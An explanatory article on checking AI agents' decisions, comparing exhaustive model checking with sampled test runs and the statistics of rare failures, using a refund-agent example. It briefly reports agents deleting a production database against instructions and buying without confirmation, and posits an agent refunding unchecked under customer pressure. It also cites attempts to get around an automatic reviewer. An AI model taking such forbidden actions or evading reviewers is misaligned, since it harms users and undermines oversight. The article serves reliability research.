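# Exhaustive and Sampled Coverage in Evaluating AI Agents' Decisions

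## What is there to cover in an agent's decisions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by querying a database, running a command, sending an email or moving money. Unlike a chatbot, which can answer a question in one reply, an agent works through a task in steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Companies use agents for programming, office work and customer service, and some of the agents' mistakes have done damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

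There are two broad ways to check an agent before trusting it with such tools. Most testers use sampled evaluation, in which they run the agent on a collection of cases and report a rate, such as finishing 80% of the tasks or breaking a rule in 2% of them. The second is model checking, which comes from hardware and software engineering. An engineer writes a mathematical description of the system (a formal model), and a program examines every state the system can reach in that description to determine whether anything in it can break a given rule.

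With either method, testers have to ask how much of what could happen the check included. For conventional programs, they can count the lines or branches of code their tests execute. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) found no widely accepted equivalent for agents. Developers use their own judgment on each project to decide which edge cases to try and what failure rate to tolerate.

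### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern. The software first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces new tokens one at a time. For each new token, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software samples one. The finished reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call. One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls, and when the user writes again,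 the loop restarts with the earlier conversation at the front of the prompt.

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the prompts, reads the replies, calls the tools and enforces any rules the developer has written into it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. The same model can be harmless in one harness and dangerous in another, because a harness can block a tool call that the model requests.

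For example, an agent might handle refunds for an online shop with four tools: it can look up an order, check the refund policy for an order, issue a refund, and email the customer. It must never refund an order unless a policy check on that order has come back with an approval. In an uneventful run, the customer asks for a refund, and the model requests the lookup, the check, the refund, and the email, in that order, then writes a closing message. The model gives five replies to five prompts, and each prompt contains everything that came before it.

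### Four sources of branching

Any of those steps could have gone differently. The first source of variation is the task and the user. Customers ask for different things, phrase the same request in different ways, and react differently to what the agent tells them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of customer-service agents, includes this variation by having a second language model play the customer. The simulated customer has fixed instructions (return the water bottle, exchange the pet bed), but its messages vary from run to run. Developers have since revised and extended the benchmark. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, the customer also has tools in the benchmark's newer telecom tasks, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as choose its own.

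Tool results are the second source. A lookup may find the order or find nothing, and a service may be down. Worse, the response can be a poor guide to what happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, separate four such cases:

- A call times out although the server has carried it out.
- A change succeeds but does not show up yet when the agent looks.
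- Only part of a compound action goes through.
- Someone else changes the record after the agent last read it.

If the refund call times out, the money may or may not have left the account, and an agent that retries without checking may pay twice.

Third, the model's own reply can vary. To isolate this variation, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models (the newest from 2025) 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. The ten runs of a task contained on average 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tools, depending on the model, and the closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. So the number of branches depends heavily on what counts as a difference. Some differences also matter more than others. Where the sequence of tools was stable across runs, 90.2% of the runs were correct, against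 61.2% where it was not. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools had no significant relation to success.

Most models have a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is, but setting it to zero does not eliminate this third source. The software should then always take the most probable token, yet in practice the replies still vary. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) attributes this partly to providers processing requests in batches, replacing low-level code, and updating models without notice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, half of them at temperature zero, and found no setting at which the scores stopped varying. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then, at the 94th, wrote that it would "search" in one run and "check" in the other. The first run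 then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

The fourth source is timing. In most benchmarks, nothing changes until the agent acts. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the clock keeps running while the model generates its reply, so a message can arrive before or after the agent commits to an action. Working on several tasks at once adds more possibilities. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one task that needs three calls in a fixed order and another that needs two. Those five calls can interleave in ten ways, without counting differences in when each result comes back. The models tested in that paper often continued a task before the result it depended on had arrived. For the refund agent, that would mean paying while the policy check is still pending.

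### Runs, states and properties

A run is one execution of the agent from start to finish, including all its actions and observations. Other authors call it a trial, and its record a transcript, trace or trajectory.

A state is everything that can affect what happens next. It includes the agent's context (the text given to the model) and the environment, such as the order database, the bank balance, and a customer's email that is still on its way. After a refund call times out, the context holds the same error message whether or not the customer has received the money, but these are two different states. A retry is harmless if the first refund failed, but could refund the customer twice if it went through.

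A branch is one possible continuation from a state. The tool-use tree consists of all the possible sequences of actions and results from one starting point, and each run follows a single path through it.

A property is a precise statement that runs must satisfy. Many safety rules for agents concern the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, gives the example that authentication must come before data access. The survey treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ and a safety property as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The refund rule has the same form. For every action aᵢ that refunds an order, an earlier action aⱼ, with j < i, must have checked the policy for that same order and returned an approval.

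A test that looks only at the end result can miss violations of a rule about the order of steps. τ-bench scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and looking for required facts in the agent's messages. As Yao and colleagues note, an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids, and still get full marks. A refund issued without checking eligibility would also pass if the order happened to qualify. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced and generally not the steps it took, since agents often find good routes that nobody foresaw. That is sensible advice for measuring ability, but the refund rule is about the steps, so testing it requires checking the record of the run.

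Coverage is exhaustive when a check includes every branch of the tree at some stated level of detail. If the check finds no violation, the tree as described contains none. Exhaustive coverage is realistic for some small systems. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, presents a model-checking framework for language models that choose each action from the current situation alone. A sampled evaluation follows some of the paths and infers a rate. If it finds no violation, we can conclude only that violations are probably rare, and how low a rate we can infer depends on the number of runs.

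### The refund tree

Suppose that the policy check times out in 1% of conversations. In 5% of those, the customer insists on getting the money immediately. In 20% of the conversations where both happen, the agent gives in and issues the refund without the check. These rates are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

The tree starts with the customer's request and the order lookup, and first splits at the policy check. If the check returns an answer, we assume that the agent always obeys it. If the check times out, the tree splits again on whether the customer insists. If the customer accepts the delay, the agent waits. If the customer insists, the tree splits one last time on whether the agent holds out or pays.

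| Path | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| The check returns an answer and the agent obeys it | 99% |
| The check times out and the customer accepts the delay | 0.95% |
| The check times out, the customer insists, the agent holds out | 0.04% |
| The check times out, the customer insists, the agent refunds unchecked | 0.01% |

The last line is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. We can multiply the rates because each applies only to the conversations that got that far. This works even if timeouts and insistence are related (a customer who has just heard about a delay may well be more insistent than usual). A shop with 10,000 such conversations a day would issue about one unchecked refund daily, but a test of a few hundred conversations would most likely show none.

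The three steps towards the failure come from a tool result, then the user, then the model's reply. The tree is also heavily simplified. Its first line groups 99% of all conversations, including every order and every wording.

### Inputs, outcomes and replies

"We tested it on everything" can therefore refer to at least three things: the inputs, meaning the tasks and what users say; the environment's outcomes, such as timeouts and late results; or the replies the model could give in the same situation. An evaluation can cover one of these fully and another hardly at all.

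Research on coding agents usually covers many inputs with one run each, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. They found that single-run scores for the same agent on the same 500 tasks differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) runs each configuration once per task in its main experiment, but acknowledges that chance may decide the result on an individual task and repeats some configurations to see how much the results vary.

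Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the distinction between inputs and replies into a formula. Let A(x, ε) be the score on question x, where ε stands for the randomness in the model's answer. Then

Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A]).

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the score fluctuates when the model answers the same question again. Suppose an evaluation has two equally common kinds of task, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.17, so most of the variation comes from the model's replies. Repeating the same tasks averages out the second term but does not reduce the first. The formula has no separate term for the environment, which is reasonable for exam questions but a gap for agents.

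τ-bench shows what can fall into that gap. Its tasks fix the customer's instructions, and its database tools are deterministic functions, so repeated runs differ only in the messages that the two models write. This is a good way to cover replies, and Yao and colleagues use it to measure how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at a task. But a deterministic tool does not time out at random. If the refund agent faced a policy check of that kind, a million runs would contain no timeouts and no unchecked refunds, and the measured failure rate of zero would be correct for the test and wrong for the shop.

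Rabanser and colleagues come closer to testing the three separately. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, one of them a version of τ-bench cut from 50 airline tasks to 26 because the rest contained errors. They repeated each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, and in another set of runs injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with the faults, but many did worse when the request was reworded and all were inconsistent across repeated runs, differences that a single score would have hidden.

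The researchers chose the 20% in that experiment, so it doesn't measure how often real tools fail. Likewise, any test that forces rare events to happen can't measure how often they happen in real use. A tester who makes the policy check time out every time, and scripts a customer who always insists, will see the refund agent break its rule in about one run in five. To calculate the overall rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester also needs the 1% and 5% rates for those two events, which have to come from the shop's records.

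## How does model checking cover every branch?

A model checker can find the unchecked refund without running the agent. It works on a formal model that an engineer has to write first, most commonly a transition system. A transition system consists of a set of states S, a set of initial states I, a transition relation T and a labelling L. L records the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "the agent has paid". T contains the pair (s, t) whenever the system can move from s to t in one step. It doesn't include how likely each move is, so the checker can find the refund without anyone knowing how often the policy check times out.

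The table below is a transition system for one order in the refund example. The only addition to the earlier tree is that the agent tries the policy check again after waiting or holding out.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer has asked for a refund | 2 |
| 2 | The agent has found the order and is waiting for the policy check | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | The check has approved the refund | 6 |
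| 4 | The check has refused the refund | 7 |
| 5 | The check has timed out | 2, 8 |
| 6 | The agent has paid after an approval | none |
| 7 | The agent has declined the request | none |
| 8 | The customer insists on immediate payment | 2, 9 |
| 9 | The agent has paid without an approval | none |

From state 5, the customer either accepts the delay, which takes the agent back to state 2, or insists. From state 8, the agent either holds out, which also leads back to state 2, or pays.

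### Searching the states

*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how TLC, a model checker for TLA+, Lamport's language for writing formal models, searches such a system. TLC keeps a queue of states to examine and a set of the states it has seen. It takes the first state from the queue, works out every possible next state, and drops the ones it has seen before. It tests each new state against the property. If the state passes, TLC adds it to the set, with a pointer to the state it came from, and puts it at the back of the queue. The current TLA+ documentation, *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*, describes the same two data structures.

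On the refund model, TLC would start at state 1 and find state 2, and from there states 3, 4 and 5. States 3 and 4 lead to 6 and 7. State 5 leads to state 8 and back to state 2, which TLC drops because it is already in the set. States 6 and 7 lead to no other states. State 8 leads to state 2 and to state 9, where the agent has paid without an approval. TLC stops there and follows the pointers back through 8, 5 and 2 to 1. In forward order, those states form the counterexample, in which the check timed out, the customer insisted, and the agent paid. The queue releases states in order of their distance from the start, so no shorter run breaks the rule.

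Suppose the developer changes the harness so that it blocks every refund with no approval on record. The transition from state 8 to state 9 disappears, and the search goes through the remaining eight states until the queue is empty. Since TLC followed every transition out of every state it reached, no run of this formal model can end in an unapproved refund. The model has infinitely many runs, because the check can time out any number of times before it returns an answer, but those runs contain only eight different states.

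### Writing the rule down

The refund rule is a safety property, which means it forbids something. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by Amazon engineers, gives an example of each for a storage service: the system never loses committed data, and it eventually responds to every request.

Engineers often write such properties in linear temporal logic. In this notation, G p means that p holds at every point of a run, F p means that p holds now or at some later point, and p W q means that p holds for as long as q has not yet come true. For one order, the refund rule is

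(¬refund) W approved

or, in words, no refund before an approval. The logic also has a stricter operator, U, which requires q to come true at some point. If the developer wrote U here, the checker would report a violation whenever the policy check refused a refund, even though the agent had correctly paid nothing.

This rule is about the order of events, so a search that looks at one state at a time can't test it directly. The checker first converts the negation of the formula into a small automaton, which reads a run step by step and accepts it if the run breaks the rule. The checker then searches the combinations of system state and automaton state. For the refund rule, the automaton only has to track whether an approval has arrived. The table above already includes this information, since it lists payment with and without an approval as separate states.

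"Every request eventually gets an answer" is written G(request → F answer), and it fails even after the developer's repair because the check can keep timing out and the customer can keep accepting the delay forever. In a finite system, the checker can find such failures by looking for a reachable loop in which the required event never happens. The developer decides whether this loop matters, and may think it absurd to plan for a service that never recovers. If so, the developer can add a fairness assumption, for example that a check the agent keeps repeating eventually returns a result, and the checker then ignores loops that violate it.

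### Why states are cheaper than paths

Suppose a process makes ten two-way choices in a row, and after each choice both options lead to the same next state. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through this process, but only 31 states: the starting state, plus three for each choice (one for each option and one where they rejoin). With twenty choices, the process has 1,048,576 paths and 61 states. A checker that records which states it has visited examines each of the 61 states once.

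The branches from the two options rejoin only if no difference between them can affect what happens later. A language model's prompt usually contains the whole history of the run, so an agent rarely returns to exactly the same state. Merging its states therefore requires a separate argument that their differences don't matter.

Remembering every state also takes a lot of memory, so TLC's set of seen states contains only a 64-bit fingerprint of each one. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already examined and skips it, along with anything reachable only through it. According to *Fingerprint collision probability* (2019), a reply on the TLA+ users' mailing list, TLC estimates the probability of a collision as d(g − d)/2⁶⁴, where g is the number of states it generated and d is the number of distinct ones. For 200 million generated states, 60 million of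 them distinct, that is about 1 in 2,200. An "exhaustive" search can therefore have a small probability of missing something, but TLC reports the estimate, and the user can repeat the search with a different fingerprint function.

### State explosion

A formal model of a shop with thirty orders, each either refunded or not, has 2³⁰ possible states, or about 1.07 billion, before it includes any customers or timeouts. Each further yes-or-no variable can double that number, a problem engineers call state explosion. In 1999, the model checker TLC needed 7.5 hours on a two-processor workstation to check a formal model with about 12 million reachable states. At that speed, a billion states would have taken about four weeks. Computers are much faster now, but ten more variables can cancel out a thousandfold speedup. However, many combinations never occur. Yu and colleagues found that real designs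 were likely to have far fewer reachable states than possible combinations.

Many designs have infinitely many states because they allow any number of processors or message queues of any length. To check such a design with TLC, the user has to choose a finite instance, such as three processors with at most three messages in each queue. TLC covers that instance exhaustively, but finding no errors in it proves nothing about four processors. Small instances can still reveal real errors. For one especially demanding specification of how a family of processors orders its memory operations, TLC could exhaustively check only an instance with two processors that issued at most one request each, and it found an error there.

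One remedy for state explosion is symbolic model checking, which represents a set of states by a formula. For example, the formula "order 1 has had a refund" represents half a billion of the shop's states. The checker computes all the successors of such a set in a single operation. Lecture slides from Stanford cite a paper by Burch and colleagues, *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*, whose title indicates the scale. But the method works well only when the formulas stay compact. Cimatti (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, notes that the usual data structure for them, the binary decision diagram, may grow exponentially.

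Partial-order reduction instead removes orderings that make no difference. Five independent actions can happen in 120 orderings, passing through 32 different states. If the property doesn't depend on the ordering, the checker can examine just one, with its six states. This would be safe for five lookups of unrelated customer orders, but not for a policy check and a refund on the same customer order, since the rule is about which comes first.

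### When is a bounded search a proof?

Bounded model checking limits the length of the runs. For a property p that should hold in every state, the checker builds the formula

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ)).

The formula is true when s₀ is an initial state, each state can follow from the one before, and p fails somewhere in the first k steps. The checker passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, they give a counterexample. If it proves there are none, no run breaks the property within k steps, and the user can try a larger k. Cimatti reports that industry adopted the method quickly after it was introduced in 1999, because it found errors in systems that other techniques could not handle.

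A clean result for k steps doesn't rule out a violation at step k + 1. In the original refund model, the unapproved refund is four steps from the start, so a search with k = 3 finds nothing wrong. But if the bound is large enough, a clean result proves that no run of any length violates the property. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) calls such a bound a completeness threshold. For a property that should hold in every state, we can find a threshold by taking the shortest route from an initial state to each reachable state. The length of the longest of these routes is a threshold. In the refund model that length is four, so a clean search with k = 4 would have proved that the property always holds.

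The threshold is often hard to find. Clarke and colleagues show that finding the smallest one is at least as hard as checking the property itself, so engineers settle for an overestimate, which can be far too large to use. A 30-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by one needs more than a billion steps to reach its last value. For liveness properties the safe bound can be even larger, because it depends on the longest run that never repeats a state. Engineers can instead show that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it must also hold at the next one. Together with a search of the first k steps that finds no violation, this proves the property for all runs, but some true properties have no small k for which this works.

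An agent's step limit can serve as the threshold for how deep a search must go. If the harness stops every run after 20 steps, and the formal model counts the same steps, a search to depth 20 that finds no violations has covered every complete run.

### Calculating a failure rate

Probabilistic model checking gives each transition a probability. If the probabilities depend only on the current state, the transition system is a Markov chain, and the checker can calculate how likely a run is to reach a bad state. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that does this for Markov chains and for Markov decision processes, in which some choices have no fixed probability.

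Let xₛ be the probability of eventually reaching the unapproved refund from state s. It is 1 in state 9 and 0 in states 6 and 7. In every other state, it is the average of the next states' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each. In the earlier version of the example, where the conversation ends once the agent has waited or held out, the rates give x₈ = 0.2, x₅ = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 and x₂ = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the same 1 in 10,000 as before.

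Multiplying along one path was enough for that, but it no longer works if the agent repeats the check, since there are then infinitely many paths to the bad state. The equations can still handle it:

- x₈ = 0.2 + 0.8x₂
- x₅ = 0.95x₂ + 0.05x₈
- x₂ = 0.01x₅

The solution is x₂ = 1/9,901, slightly worse than before because each retry is another opportunity to fail. This assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but a service that is down now may well still be down a minute later. If half of all retries time out, the rate rises to 1 in 5,050. To calculate that, the engineer has to add a state for "waiting for a retry", because the next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state.

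The answer is exact for the probabilities the engineer supplies, but those may be poor estimates. *QANAD* (2024) explains that Storm and PRISM, a similar tool, can return a formula instead of a number. If t is the rate of timeouts, c the rate at which customers then insist, and g the rate at which the agent gives in, the version with retries has a failure rate of tcg/(1 − t + tcg). The shop can see from the formula that halving any one of the three rates roughly halves the number of unapproved refunds, and it can put in better estimates later without repeating the analysis.

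### NASA's Remote Agent

In May 1999, an AI program called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for a two-day experiment. This planning and control system had no language model, but it chose its own actions and ran many tasks at once. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied model checking to it twice, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

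Researchers first model-checked the software in 1997, while it was still in development. They condensed the core services of the part that carries out plans, about 3,000 lines of code, into a 500-line formal model, which took about 12 person-weeks. The checking took about a week, and each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. They found five errors, four of them in how concurrent tasks interacted.

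One of these errors was in a background task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. Before sleeping, it compared two counters to see whether anything had happened while it was working. If a change arrived after the comparison but before the task was asleep, the task missed it and went to sleep anyway. The researchers proposed combining the comparison and the decision to sleep into a single step that nothing could interrupt.

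The Remote Agent's developers meanwhile relied on conventional testing, which found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. Less than a day into the flight, the program stopped carrying out commands because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had missed a signal because of the same gap between comparing and sleeping, in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had never triggered the error, since it required unlikely timing. The probe was otherwise healthy, and the team completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives later that week.

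The 1997 check did not include the faulty part because the developers wrote it afterwards. The researchers also had no mandate to validate the whole program, as their aim was to try out the method. Their search covered every interleaving in its formal model but could not find faults in code outside that model.

After the failure, the researchers gave themselves a weekend to find the error without being told where it was. One group read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and a second group built a formal model from them and found the deadlock. This is weaker evidence than the 1997 result because the researchers already knew there was an error and that it involved communication between two processes. Some of them also recognized the pattern from two years before, so the checker confirmed a suspicion. In 1997 nobody knew beforehand what errors there were, and the developers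 agreed that testing would probably have missed them.

### Amazon's 35-step error

Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ since 2011. The best-known case in their 2015 article is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. Its designer had already simulated lost, duplicated and reordered messages, tested the system under heavy load for long periods, and written informal proofs that it was correct. The designer then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a formal model, and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found that the database could lose data if certain failures and recoveries interleaved with other operations. The shortest sequence that led to data loss had 35 steps.

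Suppose the system had just two equally likely options at every step. A random run would follow those 35 steps about once in 34 billion attempts (2³⁵). No test team will run that many, but Amazon's storage service S3 was already handling 1.1 million requests a second when the article appeared, and at that rate 34 billion requests arrive in under nine hours. The real odds for DynamoDB are unknown, and other, longer sequences may have led to the same loss. But such rare sequences can occur at this scale, which is why the engineers refused to dismiss the error as improbable. They write that they had seen combinations of events at least as complicated in practice.

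In another case, an error appeared only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a formal model, and TLC then found the error in seconds. TLC also showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed did not work.

These accounts come from people who championed the method inside the company, and no comparison group spent the same weeks on more testing. But the errors were real, and competent engineers had missed them in reviews and tests. Other teams at Amazon were also convinced, and Amazon Web Services (2023) reported in slides that its code repositories contained more than 100 TLA+ models.

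### What if the formal model is wrong?

All of these results are about formal models. The Amazon article says engineers most often ask how they know that the running code matches the verified design, and its answer is "we do not know".

In the refund table, a refund call always succeeds because the engineer left out timeouts. Even an exhaustive search of its nine states therefore can't find the double payment that can follow a timed-out call. The Remote Agent researchers took a similar risk in 1997, when they simplified the code by hand without proving that their simplifications preserved its errors. Every error they found in the formal model was also in the code, but they acknowledged that the simplifications could have removed others.

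Having a language model write the formal model saves labor but doesn't remove this risk. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Some failures break no rule that anyone wrote down. For example, if a service slows down, its clients time out and try again, and the additional requests slow it down further, sometimes until it can't recover without help. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages, and Amazon increasingly studies them with simulations.

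The main reply to the objection is that many serious errors are already in the design. If a database's recovery procedure loses data as designed, careful programming won't fix it, and testing is a poor way to find the flaw when it takes 35 steps to appear. Engineers can also verify a counterexample easily by following it step by step to see whether the real system would do the same. When model checking finds no errors, the result is harder to apply to the real system, because the formal model must include everything the real system can do that matters for the property. The model can include more than that, though this may cause some false alarms, but if it leaves out relevant behavior, the real system could still violate the property.

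Amazon now uses PObserve, a tool its engineers built in 2023, to check whether the formal model allows the behavior recorded in a running system's logs. A developer could do the same for the refund agent, and the first log of a refund call that timed out would expose the gap in the table. But logs contain only the runs that have happened, so a mismatch that occurs once in a million runs will probably not appear in the first thousand.

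## What can sampled runs show about rare failures?

The chance that a test misses a rare failure is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of the failure in a single run. The run avoids it with probability 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, n of them all avoid it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the refund agent, p is 1 in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 conversations misses the unchecked refund about 90% of the time. A test of 10,000 conversations would produce one failure on average, but it still has a 37% chance of producing none. The tester needs 29,956 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the shop then uses the agent for 100,000 conversations, it should expect ten unchecked refunds, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

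| Failure rate | Missed by 1,000 runs | Missed by 10,000 runs | Missed by 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Large tests of agents are expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse, puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost $150,000 to $450,000. A refund conversation is shorter and should cost much less, but the developer has to repeat the test whenever the prompt, the harness or the model changes.

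### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. To find it, we look for the rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. After 1,000 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in less than about 0.3% of conversations. That would allow up to 300 unchecked refunds in 100,000 conversations, thirty times the true number. The lower limit on the failure rate is zero for any number of clean runs.

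The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 0.3% or more, at most 5% of such tests would find no failures. The limit applies to the combined rate of all failures that the grader would have recognized, including kinds that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't cover failures that the grader can't detect.

Developers often report zero failures without giving an upper limit on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports a share of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. They object that "zero is not a rate". Their own example is a small model they fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens. Two thousand samples typically contain no insecure version before or after fine-tuning, so a test of that size can't show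 whether the fine-tuning helped. They needed a few hundred thousand samples to show that it had.

The refund shop would have the same difficulty. Suppose the developer rewrites the agent's instructions and hopes this has halved the failure rate to 1 in 20,000. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is 90.5% if the change did nothing and 95.1% if it worked. After such a result, someone who had thought the two equally likely should be 51% confident that the change worked. By Kaur's formula, raising the odds that it worked tenfold would take 46,049 runs without a failure.

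Kaur also argues that critics of safety benchmarks are wrong to dismiss clean results altogether. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would miss a failure that occurs 1 time in 100 only 0.5% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence about common failures, but it is almost worthless for failures that occur 1 time in 10,000, which AdvBench would miss 95% of the time.

### More scenarios or more repeats?

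All these figures assume independent runs, but runs in real tests often aren't independent. If the policy service's timeouts come in outages, 1,000 conversations run on a single afternoon may contain none. Test prompts also tend to come in families of variants written from one template. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 unrelated ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of roughly 1% instead of 0.3%, though Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

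Repeating the same scenario is an extreme case of such a family. Suppose a tester draws scenarios at random from the shop's records. Each scenario fixes what the policy check returns and whether the customer insists, so repeated runs of it differ only in the model's replies. In a share s of the scenarios the check times out and the customer insists, and there the agent pays with probability g. If the tester draws m scenarios and runs each of them r times, the chance of seeing no failure is

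[1 − s(1 − (1 − g)ʳ)]ᵐ.

In the refund example, s is 0.0005 and g is 0.2. A budget of 30,000 runs then gives very different results depending on how the tester spends it:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 61% |
| 100 | 300 | 95% |

As r grows, the formula approaches (1 − s)ᵐ, the chance that the tester never drew a dangerous scenario, and more repeats cannot reduce it below that. Repeats are useful once the tester has such a scenario, because the failure appears in a single run only 20% of the time but in at least one of ten runs 89% of the time.

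A published result can be hard to interpret if it mixes counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the count of four refers to prompts. We can estimate from it that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts are dangerous, but users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of bad ones.

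### When can a tester stop?

A test with only two verdicts will often give the wrong one for a stochastic agent, so *AgentAssay* uses three. The developer chooses a required success rate and uses the runs to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

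Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and whose observed success rate stays at 90% as test runs are added. After 50 runs, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 100 runs it is about 83%, which is still inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the agent passes. By the same scheme, a test of 1,000 refund conversations with no failures would be inconclusive if the shop allowed 1 failure in 10,000, because the interval for the failure rate extends far above that limit.

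Adding runs until an agent passes the test makes the real error rate higher than the stated one, because each additional look at the results gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* adapts for agents, avoids this problem. It compares two hypotheses, an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁, and keeps a running total. Each failure adds ln(p₁/p₀), and each clean run adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a small negative number. The tester passes the agent if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), fails it if the total rises to ln((1 − β)/α), and otherwise continues running. α is the accepted risk of failing a good agent, and β is the accepted risk of passing a bad one.

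Suppose the shop accepts 1 failure in 10,000 runs, wants to reject agents that fail once in 1,000, and sets both risks at 5%. The sequential test then passes an agent when its total falls to −2.94 and fails it when the total rises to +2.94. A clean run lowers the total by 0.0009 and a failure raises it by 2.3. An agent without failures passes after 3,270 runs, while two failures within the first 1,800 runs would fail it. A single failure adds about 2,560 runs to the number needed to pass. A fixed-size test with the same risks would need about 6,300 runs. The refund agent, with its true rate of 1 in 10,000, would get through the first 3,270 runs without a failure 72% of the time, so the sequential test usually saves almost half the runs. Rare failures still take many runs to measure, and distinguishing 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000 with the same risks would take about 32,700 clean runs.

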